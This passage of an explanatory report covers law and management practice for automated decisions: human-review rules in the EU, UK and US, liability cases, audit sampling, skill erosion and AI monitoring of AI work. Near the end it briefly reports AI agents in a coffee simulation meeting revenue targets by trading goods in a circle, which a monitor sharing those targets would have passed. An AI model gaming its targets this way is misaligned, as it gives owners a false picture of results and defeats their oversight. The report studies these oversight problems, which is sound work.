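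A British lender can automate loan refusals without first showing that this is necessary or getting consent, which a lender in France cannot do. British firms must still tell people about such decisions, let them comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention if they ask.

### The United States

The US has no general equivalent of Article 22, but lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle a rejected applicant to the specific main reasons for the refusal. "You didn't reach the required score" is not specific enough, but "your income is too low for the amount requested" can be. This duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by using a model that nobody understands.

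California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and firms must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions on lending, housing, education, work and health care in which technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A firm must notify people beforehand, explain on request how it used the technology and, in many cases, let them opt out. It usually doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Many loan applications will fall outside the rules because the underlying privacy law exempts data that a federal financial privacy law already covers.

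In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect, with a narrower law that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person. A system whose score or recommendation affects the outcome is covered even if an employee makes the final choice.

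A firm must give notice that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the firm has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's part in it in plain language. The affected person can then ask the firm to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, but the firm has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". That phrase could become a large loophole, since reviewing a case individually almost always costs more than not reviewing it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

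The law excludes fraud prevention, marketing, and routine steps that don't affect the outcome, such as scheduling. It also treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's existing rules on insurance algorithms, so those rules would mostly cover the automated baggage claims in the earlier example instead.

The Colorado law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes this date as conditional on the attorney general finishing the detailed rules, but the law contains no such condition and only requires the rules by the same day. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

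### When does a person's involvement count?

In the EU, the UK and California, a firm can avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person decide, so it has a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. European data protection authorities anticipated this in 2018, saying that oversight must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The test in the British act is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". California's rules require a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and can change the decision.

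Colorado's definition is the most detailed, though it applies to the review a person can request after a decision. The reviewer must have training, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output".

Courts have looked at what human reviewers actually did. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to close the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what they knew or how they assessed the drivers.

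In a hypothetical case, a lender's system proposes 1,000 refusals a month. A clerk sees each one on a screen with a score and an "accept" button. She spends eight seconds on each case and accepts 990.

If 99% of the proposed refusals are right, a careful clerk would accept about 99% of them, so her acceptance rate doesn't prove that she accepts them automatically. The eight seconds she spends on each one are much stronger evidence, because nobody can read an applicant's bank statements in that time. It also matters whether she can open the file and knows what the score leaves out, and whether her manager criticises her for overturning refusals. The lender could measure her influence by adding 50 invented applications that the system wrongly refuses. If she reversed 45, her review would clearly be affecting outcomes, but if she reversed only three, the lender would have trouble convincing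 a court that she decides anything.

On these facts, a court would probably find that the system makes the decisions. The table shows how much depends on this.

| Law | Applies from | If the clerk really decides | If she only confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 | Lender is outside the rule | Lender needs one of the exceptions, plus safeguards |
| UK act of 2025 | 5 February 2026 | Lender is outside the rule | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
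| California rules | 1 January 2027 | Lender is outside the rules | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or appeal, unless the data are exempt |
| Colorado act | 1 January 2027 | Notice, explanation and review | The same |
| US Regulation B | 1970s | Specific reasons for refusal | The same |
| EU AI Act | 2 December 2027 | Competent oversight of the system | The same |

Even careful review by a clerk might not avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions if the score came from an outside agency. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the agency itself would be making an automated decision if the clerk relied heavily on its score.

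The lender could properly review every refusal. At ten minutes a case, 1,000 refusals a month would take 167 hours, or about one full-time employee's work. Alternatively, it could admit that the system decides and offer a thorough review to anyone who asks. If 5% of rejected applicants asked and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 25 hours a month. The second option is cheaper and may correct more errors than the clerk does now. A British lender can adopt it, but one in the EU first needs an exception under Article 22.

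### Do oversight duties produce only signatures?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't reliably do the checking the policies assign to them, and that the appearance of oversight makes it easier to adopt faulty systems. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who clicked "accept" instead of on those who bought the system. Green wrote about governments, but a lender has the same temptation. Much of the evidence on supervision described earlier supports his point about unreliable checking.

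Defenders of these duties can reply that bad reviews often result from bad design, which the law can address. A rule that requires training, access to the evidence and real authority is harder to satisfy with a signature than one that only requires "a human in the loop". The duties also give regulators and courts something to examine, as the Uber drivers' case showed.

A review that somebody requests also differs from routine approval. The clerk sees 1,000 similar cases, most of them correct, and has only the information on her screen. A rejected applicant who complains singles out her own case and may bring new evidence, such as proof that a recorded debt belongs to someone else with the same name. In the earlier model, such evidence lowers the information overlap between the reviewer and the system. But many people won't complain, especially if they don't know what went wrong, so the right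 to a review is worth much less without a good explanation.

Green's objection is therefore strongest against laws that let a firm avoid other duties by adding a reviewer, and weaker against rights to explanation and appeal. He proposes requiring institutions to justify using an algorithm and to show in tests that their oversight works before relying on it. None of the laws described here clearly requires a firm to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

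### Who is liable for what a system promises or buys?

Software is not a legal person, so it can't owe money or be sued. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline's actual policy, posted elsewhere on its website, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It reasoned that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether an employee or a program wrote it. That reasoning is hard to fault, though the decision binds no other court.

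The regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result two weeks later. A business information service had used software to process public records and wrongly published that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The court held the service responsible even though nobody there had personally made the mistake.

Suppliers of decision software may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who applied to more than 100 jobs claims that screening software from the US company Workday discriminated against him and other applicants. Workday argued that the employers made the hiring decisions. In 2024, a federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join. The court has not found that Workday discriminated.

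Under Colorado's new law, courts must divide fault for unlawful discrimination between the developer of a system and the firm that uses it. Neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own violations to the other, so a lender can't have its supplier agree to pay for the lender's violations. A developer that met its documentation duties can still pass on its costs by contract if the firm used the system in a way it was never meant to be used.

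Purchases by software generally bind the firm too. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about it or reviewed its terms. When the agent Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for the Stockholm café, the café would have had a weak case for refusing to pay the supplier on the grounds that no person had wanted them.

A firm can sometimes get out of a deal made by obvious mistake. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to automatic trades at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled them, and the trading firm that had gained from them sued. Singapore's highest court considered what the firm's programmer had known, and upheld the trades because he hadn't known of or expected to exploit such a mistake. Somebody who talks a shop's AI agent into an absurd discount is in a weaker position,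 since he knows that the owner wouldn't agree to it. Testing the programmer's knowledge is harder with AI agents, because a programmer can't foresee most of what a language model will agree to.

The seller may also object to the agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, arguing that Perplexity's shopping agent may not enter customers' Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission, even if the customers want it to.

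### What directors may delegate

Directors can leave decisions to software, as they can to employees, but they remain responsible for supervising it. An English court set out this principle in 1999, in reasoning that does not depend on the delegate being human. After a single trader had ruined Barings Bank, the court held that directors may delegate tasks and trust the people who do them, but must still understand the business well enough to supervise.

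In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors must be natural persons, so a board can't appoint an AI system as a member. Courts there rarely penalise directors for an honest decision that turns out badly, but they can hold directors liable for making no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or for ignoring its warnings. If an online lender let software approve every loan and lost heavily, its directors would probably not be liable if they had received monthly error rates that proved wrong. They would face a much greater risk of liability if they had never asked for any report on the software.

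Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The statute describes these experts as persons, so a board probably could not claim this protection for relying directly on a chatbot's advice. The board would be safer relying on an employee who had tested the system and could explain its limits.

Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that these duties will matter less as automation advances. Owners give managers discretion because nobody can write down in advance what to do in every situation. If software can calculate the right decision, the owners can put its instructions in the company's charter, and the remaining manager becomes more like a trustee who protects property than a director who runs a business. Fagan's example is a newsletter that a program writes, sends and charges for indefinitely.

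But Fagan accepts that no corporation has yet eliminated managers' discretion, because some changes in circumstances are impossible to foresee. Zillow could have priced homes exactly according to written instructions and still lost money when the housing market turned. Someone has to notice such a change and decide whether to stop the system, and current law holds the directors responsible for making sure someone can do so.

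## How can managers oversee decisions they no longer make?

A manager can't read every decision a busy system makes. If an insurer's software settles 10,000 claims a day, looking at each one for 30 seconds would take 83 hours, or a full day's work for more than ten people. At five minutes a claim, which is closer to a real review, it would take more than 100 people.

Managers can set the software's goal and limits in advance, such as the largest payment it may make alone. Their staff handle the cases it escalates, and the managers review its decisions afterwards. Having someone watch the system live can't replace this review, because supervisors tend to miss errors that look like good work.

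### Checking a sample

The insurer could check 300 randomly chosen claims a day, which takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance falls to 26%, although the system still makes ten errors a day.

Pooling ten days of checks gives a sample of 3,000 claims, which has a 95% chance of including at least one error even at the 0.1% rate. By then, the system has made about 100 errors. An insurer might accept that many errors in lost baggage claims but not in decisions to cancel somebody's health cover.

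These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she recognises half of them, her chance of finding one at the 1% rate drops from 95% to 78%. Finding an error also gives her little information about how common errors are. If she finds three errors in 300 claims, she would estimate a rate of 1%, but the true rate could easily be between 0.2% and 2.9%.

Firms can find rare errors sooner by checking the most suspicious cases first. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5% of hiring decisions that a bias measure ranked as most suspect found 55% of the harmed candidates, while reviewing a random 5% found 6%. But a ranking finds only the kind of error it is designed to detect. A bias measure, for example, won't flag an applicant whom the software rejected because it misread the date on her degree. In *Comprehension Audits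 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield therefore recommend choosing some audits by risk and some at random.

A mixed sample exaggerates the error rate unless the firm corrects for how it chose the cases. Suppose the insurer's software marks 500 of the day's 10,000 claims as suspicious. Staff check 200 of these and find 20 errors, then check 100 of the other 9,500 and find one. The error rate in the sample is 7%. But the rate is 10% among the suspicious claims checked and 1% among the others. Applying those rates to all the claims in each group gives 50 and 95 errors, so the best estimate for the day is 145 errors, or about 1.5%. Because 95 of those 145 errors are projected from a single error, the insurer should collect more days of data before relying on the estimate.

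*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) uses the same principle to check software that removes clues to race from documents. The plan was to check 80 of 2,081 short documents and 20 of 2,798 long ones. Each sampled short document therefore represents about 26 short documents, and each sampled long one represents about 140 long ones.

### How much checking, and how recent?

More checking can reduce total human work, up to a point. Deng (2026) simulated this in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* using past records of online payments. Software could approve a group of payments on its own only if random audits gave strong evidence that less than 2% of the group was fraudulent. Analysts decided the remaining payments and did the audits, whose results arrived three days later.

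| Share of payments audited | Share of payments that people reviewed in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With few audits, the software lacked the evidence to approve many payments, so analysts had to decide more of them, but frequent audits also took up the analysts' time. The best audit rate depends on the business. In another set of card payments, where results arrived immediately, it was 20%.

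On one simulated day with 3,267 payments, the software approved 2,777, and analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approvals. The software's permission to act was based on 6,643 earlier audits that had found 85 frauds. These audits were 15 days old on average, which matters because fraudsters change their methods.

Deng proves that no number of past audits can guarantee today's error rate unless the firm assumes a limit on how fast the rate can change. In the simulation, software handled 84% of payments when the rule assumed no change, but only 5% when it allowed for the fraud rate to rise by 0.05 percentage points a day. Somebody at the firm has to choose this allowance, and in the simulation it mattered far more than whether the firm audited 5% or 30% of payments. The simulation also treated the recorded outcome as the truth. Real analysts make mistakes, so a firm would probably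 need more audits.

### Monitoring outcomes

Auditors review one case at a time, so they miss failures that are visible only in the totals, such as a purchasing agent regularly paying slightly too much. Managers therefore also track outcomes such as complaints, reopened claims, losses and cost per unit.

Counting each day's refusals can reveal a fault on the day it starts. Suppose the insurer's software normally refuses about 800 of 10,000 claims a day, or 8%. If the claims are independent, the daily count would usually stay within about 54 of that by chance alone. A day with 900 refusals should be investigated immediately, though the cause may be a storm rather than the software. This method needs no reviewers, but it detects only changes. It would miss a rule that had wrongly refused 100 people a day from the start.

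A single outcome measure can also mislead. At Taobao, for example, repeat contacts alone would not have revealed the fall in customers' ratings.

### Keeping a group on the old process

Outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the system. A firm can isolate the system's effect by leaving a random share of its business on the old process as a comparison group.

Suppose a chain lets software order stock for 180 shops while managers keep ordering for 20 others chosen at random. If profit falls by 5% in both groups, the market is probably the cause. If it falls by 5% with the software and 1% without it, the chain should suspect the software. Twenty shops can have a bad week by chance, so the chain needs to track the gap for some time. The managers in the comparison group must not copy the software's orders.

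If the software normally earns €100 more per shop each week, keeping 20 shops on the old process for comparison costs the chain €2,000 a week. In return, the chain learns whether the software still earns the extra €100. Alibaba used a simulated comparison for its wider inventory rollout. Keeping a small group of products on the old system would have given it a direct one.

### Who answers for the result?

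According to MIT CISR, One New Zealand doesn't deploy any AI agent without a named business owner, who is accountable for what the agent does and for improving it. Owners monitor performance, test accuracy and correct the data the agent uses. The chief financial officer was the owner of an agent that reconciles financial records. A finance leader who worked within the AI team built the agent and looked after it day to day with engineers.

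This arrangement gives responsibility to people who know what correct accounts look like. It also prevents the business unit and the technical team from each assuming that the other is checking. MIT CISR doesn't report whether agents with named owners make fewer errors, but Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

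Naming a person can also be a way to blame her for something she couldn't control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water, a serious mistake that newspapers reported as human error. But the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that clogged that morning. The example shows how operators can make a real mistake and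 still receive far more than their share of the blame. Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so the paper doesn't show how often organisations misplace blame.

For responsibility to be fair, an owner needs authority, information and time. The manager who owns the insurer's claims software should be able to stop it, lower its payment limit and refuse a new version without waiting for permission. She needs to see the audit results and complaints, and somebody has to tell her when engineers change the model or its data. She also needs two and a half hours a day to check the sample, or staff who can check it for her. An executive who refuses to pay for the checks should answer for the errors they would have found.

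The senior owner of an AI agent often has the authority to oversee it but not the time. One New Zealand's division of this work between the chief financial officer and the finance leader makes sense, provided that the person who watches the agent every day can also stop it and has instructions on when to do so. Knight Capital's staff lacked such instructions.

### How many systems can one manager oversee?

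If each AI agent takes its owner three hours a week to oversee, a manager who did nothing else could oversee about 13. A company with 50 agents would need almost four such managers. Better reporting tools could reduce that time, but probably not eliminate it.

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models this limit for managers of people. Each worker takes up a share c of the manager's time:

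c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the share of a manager's time that each worker takes without AI, K is the amount of AI, and γ is how effectively it reduces routine coordination. The floor, f, is the share spent on important decisions that nobody can easily test first. A manager can handle at most 1/c workers. If c₀ is 10% and f is 2%, she can handle 10 workers without AI and at most 50 with it. If f were zero, the number could grow without limit.

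Farach assumes the floor rather than measuring it, and notes that the model would need a separate test for people who supervise AI agents. Still, the example shows why even a small amount of unavoidable attention matters, such as 2 per cent of a 40-hour week, or 48 minutes.

Firms that adopt AI seem to become flatter. Farach cites a 2025 study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 US public firms, which reduced their layers of management after adopting AI. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina and colleagues, 2023) found that investment in AI went together with a larger share of junior employees and smaller shares of middle managers and senior staff. These are associations, and the firms that invested most already had more educated workforces. The 2023 paper's data also predate today's agents.

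More recent surveys are weaker evidence. In a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, cited by Goldman (2026), about 41% of employees said their companies had cut management layers in the previous year, but firms cut managers for many reasons. O'Reilly describes a survey in which 29% of managers had gained direct reports. If these managers also become owners of AI systems, they may have less time for each system as the number of systems grows.

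### When people forget how to decide

A manager who no longer makes a decision can gradually lose the ability to judge it. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, where software had automated the accounting for fixed assets, such as machinery, for seven years. When the firm withdrew the software to simplify its IT systems, experienced accountants found that they had forgotten how to do the work.

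The accounting staff had remained responsible for the results throughout. One accountant recalled checking the software's output only roughly and mostly trusting it. This is risky in fixed-asset accounting because small mismatches can build up for years and become very hard to trace. The staff relearned the work by doing it. Checking the tax figures in a spreadsheet was slow, but it helped them understand the whole process again.

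The evidence comes from 25 interviews, mostly at this firm, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before and after. The researchers found the problem by accident while studying automation more generally. Other firms could have the same problem without knowing it, since it caused little visible trouble there until the software was gone.

A related problem is that people who use AI may not learn a skill in the first place. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding faults than those who didn't. On average, the AI users weren't significantly faster. A firm that automates the simple claims on which new employees used to learn may therefore run short of people who can handle the difficult ones.

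A whole firm can also forget how a process works. Marx and colleagues call this "uninvention", a term from earlier work on technology. It happens when a firm automates a process it never fully understood or wrote down. Suppose the owner in the oat milk example sells the shop without recording why she chose a reserve of 25 cartons. The software will keep ordering with that reserve, and if the school across the road closes, the new owner won't know whether 25 is still right.

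Ordinary performance figures may not show the loss. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that a firm can maintain its output while losing the people who could get it working again after a failure. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that switching the system off does not bring the knowledge back, because skilled staff have left and those who remain have lost confidence in their own judgement. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement, but the accounting firm's experience is consistent with them.

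Marx and colleagues suggest "intentional inefficiency", which means occasionally giving people work that the system could do. The insurer could give its staff a random 1% of claims, or 100 a day. At five minutes per claim, this would take just over eight hours in total, which ten employees could share by doing ten claims each. They should decide before seeing the system's answer, so that the insurer can also use their decisions to check the software. Because most random claims will be easy, the insurer should add difficult ones from its records. It could also have one small department practise working without the software for a day.

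Nobody has measured how much practice people need to keep their skills, and not every skill is worth keeping. An insurer needs people who can recognise an unreasonably refused claim, but probably not people who can calculate 10,000 payments by hand.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to test whether staff still understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible, who have to explain, without help from AI, its design, its results and how it can fail. No one person has to know everything, but somebody has to be able to answer on each important point. If nobody can, the organisation pauses any release that depends on the work until its staff have caught up. A failed audit shouldn't count against anyone in a performance review, because that would give people a reason to hide what they don't know.

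If a quarter of projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. The proposal is for AI developers and is untested. An insurer could try a simpler version by asking its claims team to explain ten of last week's refusals.

### Can machines take over the monitoring too?

Fagan argues that owners could eventually hand over even the monitoring of the firm. At a company whose software prepares tax returns and updates itself when the tax code changes, the directors might today have human specialists check the updates. If the software became better at this than the specialists, Fagan says, the directors would only need to make sure it stayed better, perhaps just by keeping it up to date. Similarly, nobody expects an accountant to check a calculator's sums by hand. Fagan expects owners to hand over monitoring first in parts of a business that can run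 on fixed rules.

Machines already do some monitoring well. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. An AI monitor can also read all 10,000 of the insurer's claims instead of 300.

It is harder to know whether the monitor is right. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), AI agents select and read research papers, and another agent audits random samples of 30 decisions. The auditor agreed with 90% of the decisions on which papers to consider and 83% of the later decisions on which to include. The disagreements in the second group arose because the auditor couldn't open the full paper, so the fault was in the audit rather than in the work. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, since similar models can make the same mistake. With a sample of 30, an observed agreement rate of 90% is consistent with a true rate of about 73% to 98%. The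 researchers also checked samples themselves, and a firm using such an auditor would need to do the same.

AI companies are already moving in the direction Fagan describes. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning it completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the output. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can approve work without understanding it, and that such approval is meaningless.

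The calculator comparison is persuasive for work with a right answer that somebody can check, but less so for tax advice, where the rules change and can be ambiguous. Fagan's directors would also need evidence that the software was still better than people, which is harder to get if nobody does the work any more or those who do have lost their skill. A comparison group and regular practice would keep that evidence available, but people would then still be involved in the monitoring.

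The case for keeping people in charge of a firm's aims doesn't depend on how capable the software is. AI agents in the coffee simulation met their revenue targets by trading the same goods in a circle, and a monitor with the same targets would have reported success. Somebody had to decide that the firm's aim was real sales. The owners bear the consequences of such choices, and they can disagree about what to choose even when they agree on the facts.

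People also need the power to stop the system, because the monitor may fail at the same time as the system. Maintaining this power takes little work compared with reviewing every decision, but the off switch has to work independently of the system, and staff have to know when to use it. They will sometimes stop a system that was working properly. If a mistaken stop costs the insurer €5,000 and a day of faulty payments costs €200,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above about 2.5%.

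The insurer also needs a plan for the 10,000 claims that will arrive the next day. It could pay the smallest ones under a simple rule, send urgent ones to the employees who have kept in practice, and hold the rest until the software is working again.
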